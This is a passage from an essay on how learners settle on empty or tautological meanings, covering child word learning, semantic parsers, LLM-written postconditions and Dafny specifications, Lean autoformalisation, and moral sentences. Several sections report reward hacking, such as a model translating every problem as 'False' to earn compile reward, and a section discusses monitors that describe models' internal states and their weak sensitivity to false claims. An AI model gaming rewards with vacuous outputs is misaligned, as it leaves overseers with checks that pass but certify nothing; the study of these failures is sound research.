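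None of the 746 uses in the corpus contradicted this meaning. No parent showed any doubt about how many things "every" covered, and none of the six sentences that combined it with another suitable word, such as "usually", came in a context that distinguished the two meanings. Children nevertheless learn the ordinary meaning. A child who followed the Semantic Subset Principle would start with the narrower meaning and hear nothing to change it. The size principle wouldn't help either, because it favours the smallest meaning that fits.

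A preference for simple meanings might explain the children's success, depending on how they represent meanings. If they have a mental symbol for "more than", then "more than zero" and "more than two" are about equally long, and the preference favours neither. Without that symbol, the narrower meaning has to specify three things, each different from the others, which takes longer to state than the ordinary meaning. Another possible explanation is that children don't consider the narrower meaning at all. Rasin and Aravind leave the choice between these explanations open, but both require something besides the parents' speech.

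### "Can" and "must"

Dieuleveut and colleagues studied the same problem for *modals*, words such as "can" and "must" that express possibility or necessity. If you must go this way, you can go this way, so a child who thinks "must" means "can" will usually find that sentences with "must" are true. The researchers also used the Manchester corpus, which contains 19,986 modals spoken by adults, excluding repetitions. Of these, 72.5% express possibility.

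Negation is even less reliable with necessity modals than with "every". The adults used only about 10% of these modals with a negative, and some of those uses would mislead a learner. "You must not touch it" forbids the same thing as "you cannot touch it", so it would confirm the mistake of taking "must" to mean "can". Parents also use "don't have to" politely to forbid things. One mother, whose son wanted her to break something, told him, "we don't have to break these things."

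The researchers tested how much the context reveals. They removed the modal from a mother's sentence and asked adults to choose between two replacements, one expressing possibility and one necessity, so guessing would be right half the time. Different groups saw different amounts of the conversation.

| What the adults saw | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| The sentence and the seven lines before it | 79.9% |
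| The sentence alone | 74.0% |
| The sentence with nonsense in place of its nouns, verbs, adjectives and most adverbs | 57.2% |

Using the conversation as context, 281 adults correctly guessed 87.5% of possibility modals and 72.3% of necessity modals. One helpful clue was whether the activity was pleasant. After a conversation about being ill, 96.6% correctly chose "have to" in a sentence about going to the hospital. In a separate experiment, 70 people judged whether activities from the mothers' sentences sounded fun, without seeing the modals. They said yes to 52.9% of the activities that had followed a possibility modal and 28.6% of those that had followed a necessity modal. Pleasantness can only be part of the explanation, because it correlated very weakly with the accuracy of people's guesses.

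Dieuleveut and colleagues conclude that children don't need a bias towards strong meanings. To test whether they have one anyway, the researchers repeated the guessing task with sentences spoken by the children. Adults recovered 82.1% of the possibility modals but only 50.1% of the necessity modals. For example, only 2.9% chose "have to" in one child's "I have to see a cat". The two-year-olds apparently used "can" much as adults do, and either didn't know what "must" meant or couldn't yet use it properly. One would expect the opposite if they began with strong meanings.

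Older children have similar trouble. In earlier experiments, English-speaking children up to at least the age of four accepted "must" where only "can" was right. *Children's Understanding of Modal Force* (2025) is evidence against the idea that they do this because they hear "must" too seldom. In French, necessity modals make up 62% of the modals children hear, compared with 28% in English. The study tested 36 French children aged between three and five on a story about a girl who visits shops and can reach each one by two roads. When both roads were open, the children were more likely than adults to agree that she had to take a particular one.

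These children may find necessity hard to reason about, or they may have learned a possibility meaning for "must", which is the mistake the subset problem predicts. If the second explanation is right, children recover from meanings that are too weak rather than avoiding them, and the evidence in conversation takes years to correct the mistake. A designer who hopes a machine will learn as children do should expect it to get some important words wrong for a while.

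### Learning a noun from three examples

Parents often teach nouns by pointing at things instead of making statements about them. Xu and Tenenbaum (2007) studied this with made-up words in *Word Learning as Bayesian Inference*. Someone who sees one Dalmatian called a "fep" may reasonably guess that the word means "dog". After three more Dalmatians are called "feps", "Dalmatian" seems a better guess, even though the new examples fit both meanings. If the word meant "dog", it would be a *suspicious coincidence* that all four were Dalmatians.

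The effect follows from the size principle, provided the examples are a random sample of the things the word covers. Suppose that one dog in 20 is a Dalmatian and that the learner initially thinks the word is 200 times as likely to mean "dog" as "Dalmatian". After one Dalmatian, the odds in favour of "dog" fall to 10 to 1. After two, the odds are 2 to 1 in favour of "Dalmatian", and after three they are 40 to 1.

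Xu and Tenenbaum showed adults and young children one or three examples of a new word, then asked them to pick out other things the word applied to. The three examples came from a narrow category such as Dalmatians, a middle-sized one such as dogs, or a wide one such as animals. After one example, adults usually extended the word to most of the things in the middle category but to few beyond it. After three examples from the narrow category, they mostly kept to that category. The children's choices followed a similar pattern, though less sharply, and they were reluctant to extend a word to the widest category even when the examples came from all over it.

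The results are hard to explain by elimination alone, since the extra Dalmatians don't rule out any meanings. Counting how often words and features occur together doesn't explain them either. If someone calls one Dalmatian a fep three times, or three Dalmatians once each, the word occurs with both a dog and a Dalmatian every time in both cases. But people narrow the meaning only when they see three different animals.

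The size principle applies only if the speaker chooses the examples, and children seem to take this into account. Preschoolers tended to understand a word narrowly when an experimenter picked three similar objects as examples, but more broadly when the experimenter named one object and the children picked two more like it themselves.

Spencer, Perone and colleagues later found that people narrowed the meaning when they saw the three examples together, but not when they saw them one after another. Random sampling doesn't explain this difference, but attention and memory might. Lewis and Frank (2018), in *Still Suspicious*, then ran 12 experiments with 600 participants, varying several details on which the earlier studies had differed, and reproduced both sets of results. In their data, the narrowing depended on the order of the trials rather than on whether people saw the examples together.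 This order effect suggests that participants were partly working out what the experimenter wanted.

Xu and Tenenbaum's model predicts that children who know more about kinds of dog will more readily narrow a word's meaning when all the examples are of one kind. Jenkins et al. tested this in two experiments with children aged three to five and found that those who knew more generalised more broadly. The model couldn't reproduce this result even when the researchers gave it children's own judgements of similarity. Children do seem to narrow meanings when the examples are all of one kind, but it is less clear that they do so by Bayesian calculation.

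Children have other ways of reaching narrow meanings. Choe and Papafragou (2023) describe a bias towards middle-sized categories so strong that naming a poodle can make children worse at grouping it with other poodles. Adults can help by naming the familiar category first and then distinguishing a kind within it, as in "this is a dog, and it's the kind called a poodle". This is a remark about meaning, and a child can use it only if they already understand "dog" and "kind".

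### How far a machine could do the same

The rule against telling people what they already know would exclude many of the problematic readings so far. If every sentence with "every" were a tautology, all 528 of the parents' statements would be pointless, not just 94. "Something exists" would be equally pointless, as would the reading that assigns each sentence a different fact about grains of sand, which bans on tautologies and repeated meanings did not exclude. The rule also excludes "It is raining or there has been no earthquake here today", because the listener could have taken it for granted. It doesn't exclude "I believe that it is raining" or "it is raining or I am mistaken about whether it is", since somebody indoors might not know either.

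To apply the rule, a learner must know what the speaker and listener have in common, and it usually learns this by understanding the rest of the conversation. Fluent English speakers who lacked that understanding, in the nonsense version of the modal experiment, did no better than chance on most necessity modals, even though they could still read all the small grammatical words. A machine that had to learn every word at once would start in a worse position than these participants. A child learning "every", by contrast, already knows "toy" and "broken", much as Wilson's interpreter knew all of Charles's words except "Caesar".

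The candidate meanings in these studies were also few and sensible. The adults guessing modals chose between two words, and Rasin and Aravind focused mainly on one weaker and one stronger rival. Xu and Tenenbaum built their model's candidates from people's ratings of how similar the objects were, grouping similar objects into clusters and those into larger clusters. This allowed "Dalmatian" and "dog" but ruled out "Dalmatian or teapot" and a list of the particular animals seen so far. None of the experiments tested whether children ever consider an unrelated tautology, such as 2+2=4, as the meaning of a sentence about the weather.

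A designer could borrow this method for nouns by collecting similarity ratings and allowing only the resulting clusters as meanings. This would be harder for "every", because people can't rate its candidate meanings by looking at pictures. The designer would have to choose a notation for the candidates. With the wrong notation, a machine could receive everything the 12 children heard and still conclude that "every" needs at least three things.

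## Empty formulas and descriptions in machine learning

Engineers already build systems that translate sentences into formulas or short programs that a computer can evaluate. In these systems the tautological reading is usually the formula "true", so engineers can count how often it appears. They have encountered it in several fields, mostly without reference to the philosophy, and have had to find ways to block it.

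### Parsers that learn from true and false labels

A *semantic parser* translates a sentence into a program. Writing the correct program for each training sentence takes expertise, so in the 2010s researchers looked for labels that anyone could supply. In the Natural Language Visual Reasoning dataset, each item is a picture of coloured shapes, a statement about it and a label, "true" or "false". The parser has to find a program that returns the right label when run on the picture, without any correct programs to learn from.

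*Weakly-supervised Semantic Parsing with Abstract Examples* (2017) uses the term *spuriousness* for the problem that a wrong program can return the right label. If the label is "true", a program that ignores the picture and always returns "true" matches it as well as the correct program does. So does any program that describes some other fact about the picture. *Enforcing Consistency in Weakly Supervised Semantic Parsing* (2021) gives an example of four candidate programs for one sentence. All four return "true", but only one expresses what the sentence means.

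This learner has an advantage over one trained only on assertions, because some of its labels are "false". *Weakly Supervised Semantic Parsing with Execution-based Spurious Program Filtering* (2023) describes the task as pairing each sentence with several pictures and a label for each picture. A single "false" label eliminates the program that always returns "true". Other wrong programs are harder to remove. Suppose a wrong program matches each label half the time, independently. It fits four labels with probability 1/16, so a parser that searches through a million such programs will find about 62,500 that fit.

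The 2021 paper addresses this problem by comparing sentences. If two statements both mention a yellow block, their programs should handle that phrase the same way, and a program that fits one sentence by luck will seldom agree with the programs for related ones. A new formal language, in which a phrase keeps the same translation across contexts, raised the benchmark's main score by 8 percentage points. Adding training for consistency brought the improvement over the best earlier parser to 10%. Training still needs statements labelled false, because a parser that translated every sentence as "true" would be perfectly consistent.

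A wider range of possible answers also helps. In another dataset, the sentences are questions about tables, and the answer may be a name or number from any cell, so a program that always returns the same thing will almost never be right.

### Conditions that every correct program meets

Programmers describe what their code should do in ordinary English, and the code often does something else. A *postcondition* states in checkable form what must be true after a piece of code has run. Suppose a function should remove every number that occurs more than once from a list, turning 1, 2, 3, 2, 4 into 1, 3, 4. A good postcondition is that each number in the output occurs exactly once in the input.

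In *Can Large Language Models Transform Natural Language Intent into Formal Method Postconditions?*, Endres, Fakhoury and colleagues (2023) had three language models write postconditions for 164 short Python functions from their English descriptions. They counted a postcondition as correct if it held on every test input, an average of 775 per function, when they ran a reference version of the function. This is a truth score, and they note that the expression "true" passes it for any function.

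They therefore added a second score for the correct postconditions, the share of faulty programs that each one rejects:

faulty programs that violate the postcondition on some test / all faulty programs.

This requires a supply of faulty programs. Software testers usually make them by changing a symbol or two in a correct program, but Endres and colleagues thought these changes imitated real mistakes poorly. They asked GPT-3.5 to write each function 200 times, and another 200 times with a deliberate error, then kept the versions that failed the tests in different ways. The median function had 55 faulty versions.

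They also varied the instructions. In one version, they told the model to capture only one aspect of what the function does. GPT-4, given only the English description, produced the following results.

| Instructions | Postconditions that are correct | Faulty programs that a correct one rejects, on average | Postconditions that reject every faulty program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 63% | 85% | 35.1% |
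| Capture one aspect only | 77% | 52% | 9.2% |

Asking for less made the postconditions more often true and much less useful. Anyone choosing between the two by correctness would pick the second. But suppose a programmer asks for one postcondition and throws it away if it turns out to be incorrect. The standard instructions then catch roughly 0.63 × 0.85, or 54%, of faulty programs, and the modest ones only 0.77 × 0.52, or 40%. (The averages weight the functions differently, so these products are approximate.)

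For example, one function should replace single spaces in a text with underscores and longer runs of spaces with a dash. Under the standard instructions, GPT-4 tried to describe both replacements and got it wrong, but under the modest ones it wrote only that the output contains no spaces. That is correct, but a program that always returned an empty text would also satisfy it.

Type checks were a greater danger than the literal formula "true". Endres and colleagues classified 900 of GPT-4's modest postconditions by hand and found that 47.4% included a check on the type of the output, such as whether it is a whole number. These checks rejected 27% of the faulty programs, and only 14% of those in which GPT-3.5's mistake was unintentional. The functions' headings often state the type already, so few programs get it wrong. A type check is thus almost certain to be true, like "something exists"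 in the weather example. Checks that part of the output equals a calculated value rejected 89% of the faulty programs, but only 17.5% of the 900 postconditions included one.

### Rewarding a model for ruling things out

Measuring weakness only afterwards doesn't stop a model from producing weak conditions. *SpecRL* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) made the measure part of the training. The model is given a finished program in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, and has to add a *specification*, which states what inputs the program accepts and what it guarantees for them. The verifier then tries to prove that the program meets the specification for every permitted input. The specification "ensures true" guarantees nothing, so every program meets it.

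The verifier checks that the specification allows everything the program can do, but not that it allows only what the program can do. Suppose a program returns the largest number in a list, and its specification requires the result to be at least as large as every number in the list. The verifier accepts this specification, even though the specification would also allow the answer 100 for the list 3, 1, 4, 1, 5. This weakness matters because the verifier uses only the specification, not the program's code, when it checks the rest of the software. Another program that needed the result to be a member of the list could not rely on that.

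To test the converse, Huang and colleagues run the program on an input, record the output and replace it with a wrong one. For the list above they would pair the input with 14, the sum, or with 3, which is in the list but isn't the largest. Since the program always gives the same output for the same input, these pairs are impossible, and a good specification should reject them. The reward for a specification is

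The score is the sum of 0.05 if the model's output contains usable code, 0.15 if it compiles, 0.30 if the verifier accepts it, and 0.50 times the share of impossible pairs that it rejects.

"Ensures true" would earn 0.50 without rejecting any pairs, while a serious attempt that compiled but failed verification would earn 0.20. Early in training, when most serious attempts fail, a model could settle on the empty answer and take a long time to abandon it. Huang and colleagues therefore give no reward to "ensures true", or to "requires false", which makes a specification empty by permitting no inputs. Such a ban only moves a truth-maximising learner to the next weakest candidate, but here the last term of the reward gives the model a reason to write a stronger specification.

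They tested what each part of the reward contributes, using a small model of 1.5 billion parameters. With the full reward, 4.4% of the model's specifications passed the verifier, and the specifications rejected 22.2% of the impossible pairs. Without the term for rejecting pairs, the rejection rate fell to 19.1%. Without the term for passing the verifier, the rejection rate rose to 29.4%, but the pass rate fell below the 1.7% measured before training. So rewarding content alone also went wrong, as Carnap and Bar-Hillel's measures would lead us to expect, because the model ruled out a great deal, including things the program really does.

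The training produced limited gains. When a seven-billion-parameter model had eight attempts at each program, the training raised the share of programs with a verified specification from 11.2% to 16.8% and the share of impossible pairs it rejected from 21.4% to 27.0%.

An alternative is to reward a specification for being at least as strong as the reference specification that the dataset supplies for the program. This works poorly for a program that searches a list for an item and reports whether it found it. The reference specification requires only that the item be in the list if the program reports success, so it rejects just two of eight impossible pairs. A model trained on the comparison added a condition about the first position in the list, which earned full reward, but its specification still missed three pairs. The model trained on impossible pairs could earn more reward by rejecting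 those too, and it arrived at a specification that rejects all eight.

Weak specifications also occur in real projects. *MutDafny* (Amaral, 2025) introduced errors into 794 real Dafny programs and looked for those that the specifications failed to detect. Inspecting some of these by hand, Amaral found five specifications that needed strengthening, or one for every 241 lines of code. Such searches can raise false alarms, because a verifier sometimes fails to complete a proof even when the specification is strong. *DafnyCert* (2026) therefore adds a separate step that certifies a specification as weak.

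A weak specification in a training set can do further damage. In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), a model earned rewards for writing programs that met given specifications. The specification for one puzzle, about packing cowbells, required only that the answer not be negative. A program that always returned the same non-negative number could earn the full reward. Like the cleaning robot with the convenient reading of its orders, this model benefited from the weak specification, but it hadn't produced that specification.

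All these measures need a standard for what counts as wrong behaviour. Endres and colleagues use a reference program, while Huang and colleagues use the program that the specification describes. If that program has a bug, the specification with the highest reward describes the bug accurately. The learner that rewarded content in the weather example had a similar fault when it took "it is raining" to mean "I am saying 'it is raining'".

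### Theorems that say nothing

Mathematicians increasingly write theorems in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. *Autoformalisation* means having a machine translate ordinary mathematical prose into such a language. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) explains that Lean's proof checker certifies only that a proof establishes the formal statement, so someone has to confirm by other means that the formal statement matches the original. *Beyond Compilation* (2026) separately requires that a statement compile, meaning that Lean can interpret it, and that it be *faithful*, meaning that it makes the same claim as the prose.

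In *FormaRL*, Huang, Jin and colleagues (2025) rewarded a model if its translation of a problem compiled and a language model judged it consistent with the original. When they removed the consistency check, the model soon gave the same short statement for every problem, "False", with a placeholder where the proof should be. All its translations compiled, but none matched the original problem.

A truth-maximising rule leads to tautologies, but this model ended up with a contradiction because its reward depended on compiling, and a statement doesn't have to be true to compile. Lean accepts "False" as a well-formed statement, just as "it is raining and it is not raining" is a grammatical English sentence. If the reward had also required a proof, "False" would have received no reward and "True" would have been the easiest choice. When the compiler was removed instead of the judge, the model copied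 the English of the problem into its answer. The judge approved 75% of these answers, but hardly any compiled. With both checks in place, the share of translations that passed both on a set of undergraduate problems rose from 4% to 26%.

More capable systems produce translations that compile far more often, but many of these are still not fully faithful. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Lean-GAP*, ran six systems on the 1,966 exercises in a standard algebra textbook. The best was OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, which could read Lean's error messages and try again. It got at least part of the translation to compile for 95.5% of the exercises. A second model, Claude Opus 4.7, rated 51.2% of Codex's files faithful, 38.4% partly faithful, 5.8% unfaithful and 4.6% vacuous. The vacuous share for the other systems ranged from 1.3% to 20.2%. Lee and colleagues did not calibrate the judge model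 against experts, so they trust its ratings more for comparing systems than as absolute figures.

They also searched the files of the five systems other than Codex for obviously empty statements. These are some of the patterns, with the highest count for any one system.

| Pattern | Highest count |
|---|---|
| The theorem's conclusion is "True" | 85 |
| "There is an *x* such that True" | 66 |
| The exercise's central concept is defined as "True" | 14 |
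| "*P* or not *P*" | 1 |

The third pattern is the most deceptive because the theorem may have the structure and wording of a faithful translation, and a reader will notice that it is empty only by looking up the definition. The 85 conclusions of "True" came from a small version of DeepSeek-R1 that produced nothing for more than half of the exercises. The model probably produced "True" when it could not translate an exercise, since nothing in the set-up rewarded it for empty statements.

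Codex offers a better test of the effect of selection, because it runs on GPT-5, which Lee and colleagues also tested with a single attempt at each exercise. A system that keeps revising until Lean accepts its output might drift towards statements that are easier to express. The judge found the conclusion too weak in 17% of Codex's files and 10% of GPT-5's, and rated 4.6% of Codex's files vacuous against 2.2% of GPT-5's, but it marked trivially true statements slightly less often in Codex's files. Codex also produced translations for some exercises that GPT-5 had failed to translate, and these may be harder. The comparison suggests that retrying favours weak statements but doesn't establish it.

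Exercises that require an answer instead of a proof can be empty in a subtler way. In one, the solver must find how many times each number on a twelve-hour clock must be added to itself to return to zero. For 2 the answer is 6. Lee and colleagues leave a blank for the answer, and a solver can fill it with "the number of times one must add it to itself to return to zero". The theorem is then that this number equals itself, and Lean accepts the proof in one step. To prevent this, Lee and colleagues use a script that checks whether a submitted answer has the form the exercise requires.

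### Checking whether a theorem is empty

The simplest remedy is to instruct the model not to write empty statements. *AI-Assisted Auto-formalization for Trustworthy Scientific Computing* (2026) uses a prompt which states that wrong, vacuous or trivially true statements are the leading failure of autoformalisation. The model is instructed not to weaken a conclusion to make a proof go through, and to leave the proof unfinished if the faithful statement is too hard to prove. This removes some of the pressure towards weak statements, provided that training doesn't reward finished proofs whether or not their statements are faithful.

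*Beyond LLM Judge* (Mei and Douglas, 2026) adds mechanical tests. Mei and Douglas translate a reference work on special functions (the functions beyond sines and logarithms that recur in physics) into Lean and check each theorem in three ways. First, language models compare it with the original, partly by one model translating the Lean back into English and another comparing the two English versions. A program then calculates both sides of an equation at sample points. Finally, a *vacuity check* looks for theorems that are true for the wrong reason.

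The vacuity check first runs Lean's most basic proof methods, which should not be enough to prove a substantial theorem. It then takes the finished proof and replaces the theorem's conclusion with a meaningless symbol. If the proof still works, it never used the conclusion, most likely because the theorem's assumptions contradict each other. Anything follows from a contradiction, so "if *A* and not *A*, then *B*" is a tautology whatever *B* is. Mei and Douglas introduced the check after finding such a case. A theorem about the zeros of a function had two assumptions that could not both be true, but the models had rated its translation faithful because each part looked reasonable.

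The numerical check catches false equations, but it can't detect that a statement has been weakened, because weakening a true statement never makes it false. Mei and Douglas point out that the check may miss a theorem whose range is too narrow. If the original holds for all positive numbers and the translation only for those above ten, every sample the program draws from the translation will come out right.

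They compared the three checks, used together, against single language models acting as judges, on three sets of statements already labelled correct or incorrect. The table shows the share of accepted statements that were wrong.

| Collection | Three checks together | GPT-5.5 alone | Opus 4.6 alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Special functions | 4.8% | 15.7% | 31.0% |
| Graduate mathematics | 1.9% | 4.4% | 9.2% |
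| Undergraduate mathematics | 9.2% | 14.8% | 21.4% |

The checks also reject many good translations. They rejected 45.1% of the correct statements about special functions, while GPT-5.5 alone rejected 17.6%. Mei and Douglas chose this strictness because others will build on the library, and a person can restore a good statement that the checks have rejected. The figures cover errors of every kind, including wrong signs and missing conditions, so they don't show how much the vacuity check alone contributes.

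Two mathematicians have still read and checked the statement of each of the 430 exercises that Lee and colleagues have released, and they found this harder and slower than any other part of the project.

### Learning a rule from examples that obey it

The cases so far all include a source of instances that a good formula should reject. The problem is worse when a learner sees only examples that obey the rule it is trying to find, like a child who hears only true sentences.

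Engineers study this with *linear temporal logic*, a formal language for describing events over time. It combines "and", "or" and "not" with operators such as "at some point", "always from now on" and "until". It can express, for example, that a machine eventually answers every request, or that a door stays locked until someone enters a code. The learner receives records of behaviour, called traces, and must find a formula that describes them.

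The usual version of the task supplies traces of both kinds, some that obey the rule and some that break it. It always has a solution of no interest. As *Constrained LTL Specification Learning from Examples* (2024) sets it out, one finds for each good trace *a* and each bad trace *b* a formula φ(*a*, *b*) that is true of *a* and false of *b*, and combines them:

for some good trace *a*, φ(*a*, *b*) holds for every bad trace *b*.

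This formula separates the two groups perfectly but only restates the data, much as the list of days restated the weather speaker's reports. *Learning Linear Temporal Properties* (2018) therefore looks for the shortest formula that separates the groups, on the grounds that people understand short formulas more easily.

When there are no bad traces, the requirement that φ(*a*, *b*) hold for every bad trace is satisfied automatically, so the combined formula is true of everything. Looking for the shortest formula doesn't help, because nothing is shorter than "true". A preference for short formulas prevents the learner from memorising its data when it has both good and bad traces, but leads it to the tautology when it has only good ones.

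*Learning Interpretable Temporal Properties from Positive Examples Only* (2022) deals with this by turning the preference round. Length becomes a limit, and the learner looks for strength within it. The formula it seeks must

1. have no more than *n* symbols and be true of every trace in the data, and
2. have no strictly stronger rival that also meets the first condition.

The second condition excludes the formula "true" whenever any other formula within the length limit fits the data. It combines Crain's proposal that children start from the strongest meaning with a limit on length, which keeps the learner from just listing what it has seen.

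A small invented example shows how much depends on the limit. Suppose each trace records four days as wet or dry, so there are 16 possible traces, and the learner has seen two of them, wet-wet-dry-dry and wet-dry-dry-dry. These formulas are true of both traces, and their lengths count every symbol in the standard notation.

| Formula | Symbols | Traces it allows (of 16) |
|---|---|---|
| True | 1 | 16 |
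| The first day is wet | 1 | 8 |
| The first day is wet and some day is dry | 5 | 7 |
| The first day is wet and the last is dry | 6 | 4 |
| The first day is wet and every day from the third on is dry | 7 | 2 |

With a limit of one symbol, the learner concludes that the first day is wet. With a limit of seven, it can adopt the last formula, which allows only the two traces it has already seen, so no formula that fits could allow fewer. But two traces are poor evidence that rain never lasts into a third day. The limit has the same role as Levi's degree of boldness, and the data don't determine it. If the designer sets it too low, the formula rules out little, while a limit that is too high lets the formula fit accidents of the sample.

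The method also assumes that every trace is correct. A learner that must make all its examples true will weaken its formula to fit a single bad one. If somebody mislabelled a trace that began with a dry day, the learner could no longer conclude that the first day is wet, however many correct traces it had seen. The weather speaker is wrong 5% of the time, so such a learner's formula would soon move back towards "true".

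### Describing what goes on inside a model

A computer can evaluate formulas, but not English sentences. Researchers who want to monitor AI systems also use models that describe the internal states of other models in ordinary English, and it is much harder to tell whether these descriptions are true or how much they rule out. In a paper on this problem, Denamganaï observes that a player can win a game that rewards any true description by saying nothing.

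The paper's answer is to measure how informative each description is. Let μ(*c*) be the share of internal states of which the description *c* is true. Then

informativeness of *c* = −log μ(*c*).

This is Carnap and Bar-Hillel's second measure, with internal states in place of possible situations. "The model is processing text" is true of every state, so it scores zero. A description that is true of one state in a thousand scores about 10 bits. The aim is to choose the highest-scoring true description of a state, but nobody can yet look up whether a description of a model's internal state is true.

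Denamganaï studies natural language autoencoders, which avoid that problem because their training does not score truth. One model turns an internal state, which is a long list of numbers, into an English description. A second model receives only the description and tries to reconstruct the numbers. Training rewards both models together for how close the reconstruction is. An empty description would give the second model no information about the numbers, so this reward discourages emptiness. It is nearly the opposite of a truth score, because it favours descriptions that distinguish one state from another, whether or not they are true.

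An experiment by Zhang and Turner, which Denamganaï summarises, provides evidence that such training can succeed even when the descriptions are false. They started one autoencoder on implausible descriptions and another on ordinary ones. After training, the first reconstructed the internal states almost as well as the second, accounting for 68% of the variation against 70%. A language model rated 0.7% of the first autoencoder's claims as plausible, and 7.6% of the second's.

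Denamganaï's own experiment tests whether the descriptions at least help a reader tell true claims from false ones. It uses a released autoencoder and the internal states of a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B, near the end of 40 conversations. The second half of the autoencoder stands in for a human monitor. It reconstructs a state's numbers from each of several candidate descriptions and selects the description whose numbers are closest to the real ones. This is a generous test, since a human monitor would not have the real numbers.

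In the first part, the rivals were descriptions of other conversations, eight for each of the 40 conversations. The stand-in ranked the right description higher in all 320 comparisons. In the second part, the rivals were copies of the right description with one claim made false. For example, one described a user's question as being about copyright when it was about trademarks. The stand-in ranked the original higher only 60.2% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Across 35 conversations, the 95% interval was 47% to 73%, so this result is compatible with guessing. There may still be a weak signal, because swapping words without making sure this made a claim false gave results even closer to 50%.

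The stand-in was more sensitive to wording than to truth, which may explain this result. Making one claim false moved the reconstruction an average of 0.06 degrees further from the real state, measured as the angle between the two lists of numbers. A light rewording that kept every claim true moved it by 1.78 degrees, and using the description of a different conversation moved it by almost 24.

The experiment supports only limited conclusions because it assumes that the autoencoder's original description is true, and the implausible claims in Zhang and Turner's study give some reason to doubt that. It also tests only claims that one can check by reading the conversation, which leaves out the claims that matter most to a monitor, such as claims about what the model intends to do.

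The experiment also tests only whether a description can be distinguished from an equally detailed rival, not whether descriptions become empty. The rivals add or change content but never remove it. Denamganaï proposes deleting claims as a next step. Removing a false claim should improve the reconstruction more than removing a true one. To test whether descriptions become empty, researchers would still have to train the first model on a reward for truth alone and check whether its descriptions shrink towards "the model is processing text".

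## Statements about values, which do not change with the circumstances

The remedies that work best all rely on how people's use of a sentence varies with the circumstances. For example, people say "it is raining" on some days and not on others, and the pattern shows what they mean. A machine that learns values from language also has to interpret sentences such as "cruelty is wrong", which people accept whatever the circumstances, so there is no such pattern to learn from.

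### Occasion sentences and standing sentences

In *Word and Object*, Quine (1960) distinguishes two kinds of sentence. People accept or reject an *occasion sentence*, such as "it hurts" or "his face is dirty", only when something in the present situation prompts them, and they have to look again each time. With a *standing sentence*, they can repeat their earlier answer without looking. The difference is one of degree. The right answer to "*The Times* has come" changes daily, the answer to "the crocuses are out" changes yearly, and the physicists Michelson and Morley rejected "there is ether drift" only after a delicate optical experiment. "Cruelty is wrong" is even more of a standing sentence, since hardly any experience would lead most people to reject it.

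Quine observes that the less people's answers to a sentence vary, the fewer clues they give to its meaning. Suppose a learner asks someone on 100 days whether cruelty is wrong and hears "yes" every time. If the intended reading and the tautological reading both predict "yes" with probability 0.99, each gives the 100 answers a probability of 0.37, so the odds between them do not change. The mutual information between the answers and the circumstances, which helped interpret statements about the weather, is zero here.

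Asking about the negation also fails to expose empty meanings of value statements, though it did so for "it is raining". If the learner asks about "cruelty is wrong" and "cruelty is not wrong" every day for 100 days, the speaker says yes to the first and no to the second every time. A learner who reads the first as 2+2=4 and the second as its denial gets all 200 answers right.

Quine's advice to translators even points towards such a reading. He calls a sentence *stimulus-analytic* for speakers who would accept it whatever they experienced. The term covers "there have been black dogs" as well as 2+2=4. Ideally, a translation renders each stimulus-analytic sentence as another stimulus-analytic sentence. A linguist with no other evidence could therefore translate "cruelty is wrong" as "there have been black dogs".

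People are more likely to say "cruelty is wrong" when somebody has just kicked a dog, which suggests that the sentence has something to do with cruelty. But the rule that speakers don't tell people what they already know, which excluded many empty meanings of "every", can't exclude the empty reading here. The listener already believes that cruelty is wrong, so the remark is as redundant on the correct reading as on the empty one.

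### When the correct proposition is the empty one

A second difficulty would remain even with more evidence about speakers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience in Ethics* describes a bank manager who wrongly embezzles a client's money. It seems that no other act could be right if it matched this one in every other respect, including the sum, the trust betrayed and all the consequences. Many philosophers conclude that things cannot differ morally without also differing in some other way.

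This dependence has a weak and a strong version. The weak version applies only within each possible world, so it allows one world where acts are right if they maximise happiness and another where they are right if they satisfy Kant's categorical imperative. The strong version applies across all possible worlds and rules this out. If basic moral truths are necessary, as the strong version suggests, then "cruelty is wrong" is true in every possible situation, as is "2+2=4". If a proposition is just the set of situations in which it is true, the two sentences express the same proposition. By this standard, a learner that interprets "cruelty is wrong" as "2+2=4" has found the right proposition, even though it has learned nothing about cruelty.

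Some philosophers deny that moral truths hold in every possible situation. They think these truths have only *normative necessity*, by analogy with the laws of nature. Those laws forbid anything to travel faster than light, but in the widest sense of "possible" they might have been different. If basic moral principles are like this, "cruelty is wrong" does rule out some situations. But no speaker or learner will ever be in one of them, so the sentence is as uninformative to a learner as "something exists". Other philosophers deny that moral statements are true or false at all, in which case a truth score doesn't apply to them.

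### Meanings finer than sets of situations

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on hyperintensionality describes the two main ways philosophers separate such meanings. One is to treat propositions as structures, so that "Robin loves Batman" expresses the ordered triple ⟨Robin, loving, Batman⟩, which differs from ⟨Batman, loving, Robin⟩. "Cruelty is wrong" then has cruelty and wrongness among its parts, while 2+2=4 has numbers. The other is to keep propositions as sets of worlds but add *impossible worlds*, which represent ways things could not have been. In some of these, cruelty is fine and 2+2 is still 4, so the two sentences express different sets.

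M. J. Cresswell, who helped develop the structured approach, came to think that an argument about "not" refutes it as an account of what makes sentences true. Suppose the denial of a proposition is the proposition that is true whenever the first is false. Neither "Cruelty is wrong" nor "2+2=4" is false in any situation, so they have the same denial. Denying that denial should give back the original proposition, but it can give back only one, so the two must be the same proposition. To avoid this conclusion, defenders of finer meanings have to reject this simple account of denial and find another.

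Robert Stalnaker keeps the view that propositions are sets of possible worlds. He explains the apparent differences between necessary truths by arguing that someone who fails to recognise one doesn't know which proposition the sentence expresses. This describes the machine in this case fairly well, but it is less plausible for people. A mathematician who wonders whether every even number above two is the sum of two primes understands the question, and so does someone who wonders whether it is wrong to eat meat.

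Finer meanings don't help a truth-maximising learner, and they can harm it. If meanings are sets of possible situations, "cruelty is wrong" and 2+2=4 must have the same probability, so the soft rule penalises the correct reading and the arithmetical reading equally. If finer meanings make them different propositions, the learner can be certain that 2+2=4 but only 97% sure that cruelty is wrong. The soft rule then subtracts 0.044 bits from the correct reading's score for each such statement and nothing from the arithmetical reading's, so the correct reading loses a 100-bit advantage after 2,276 statements.

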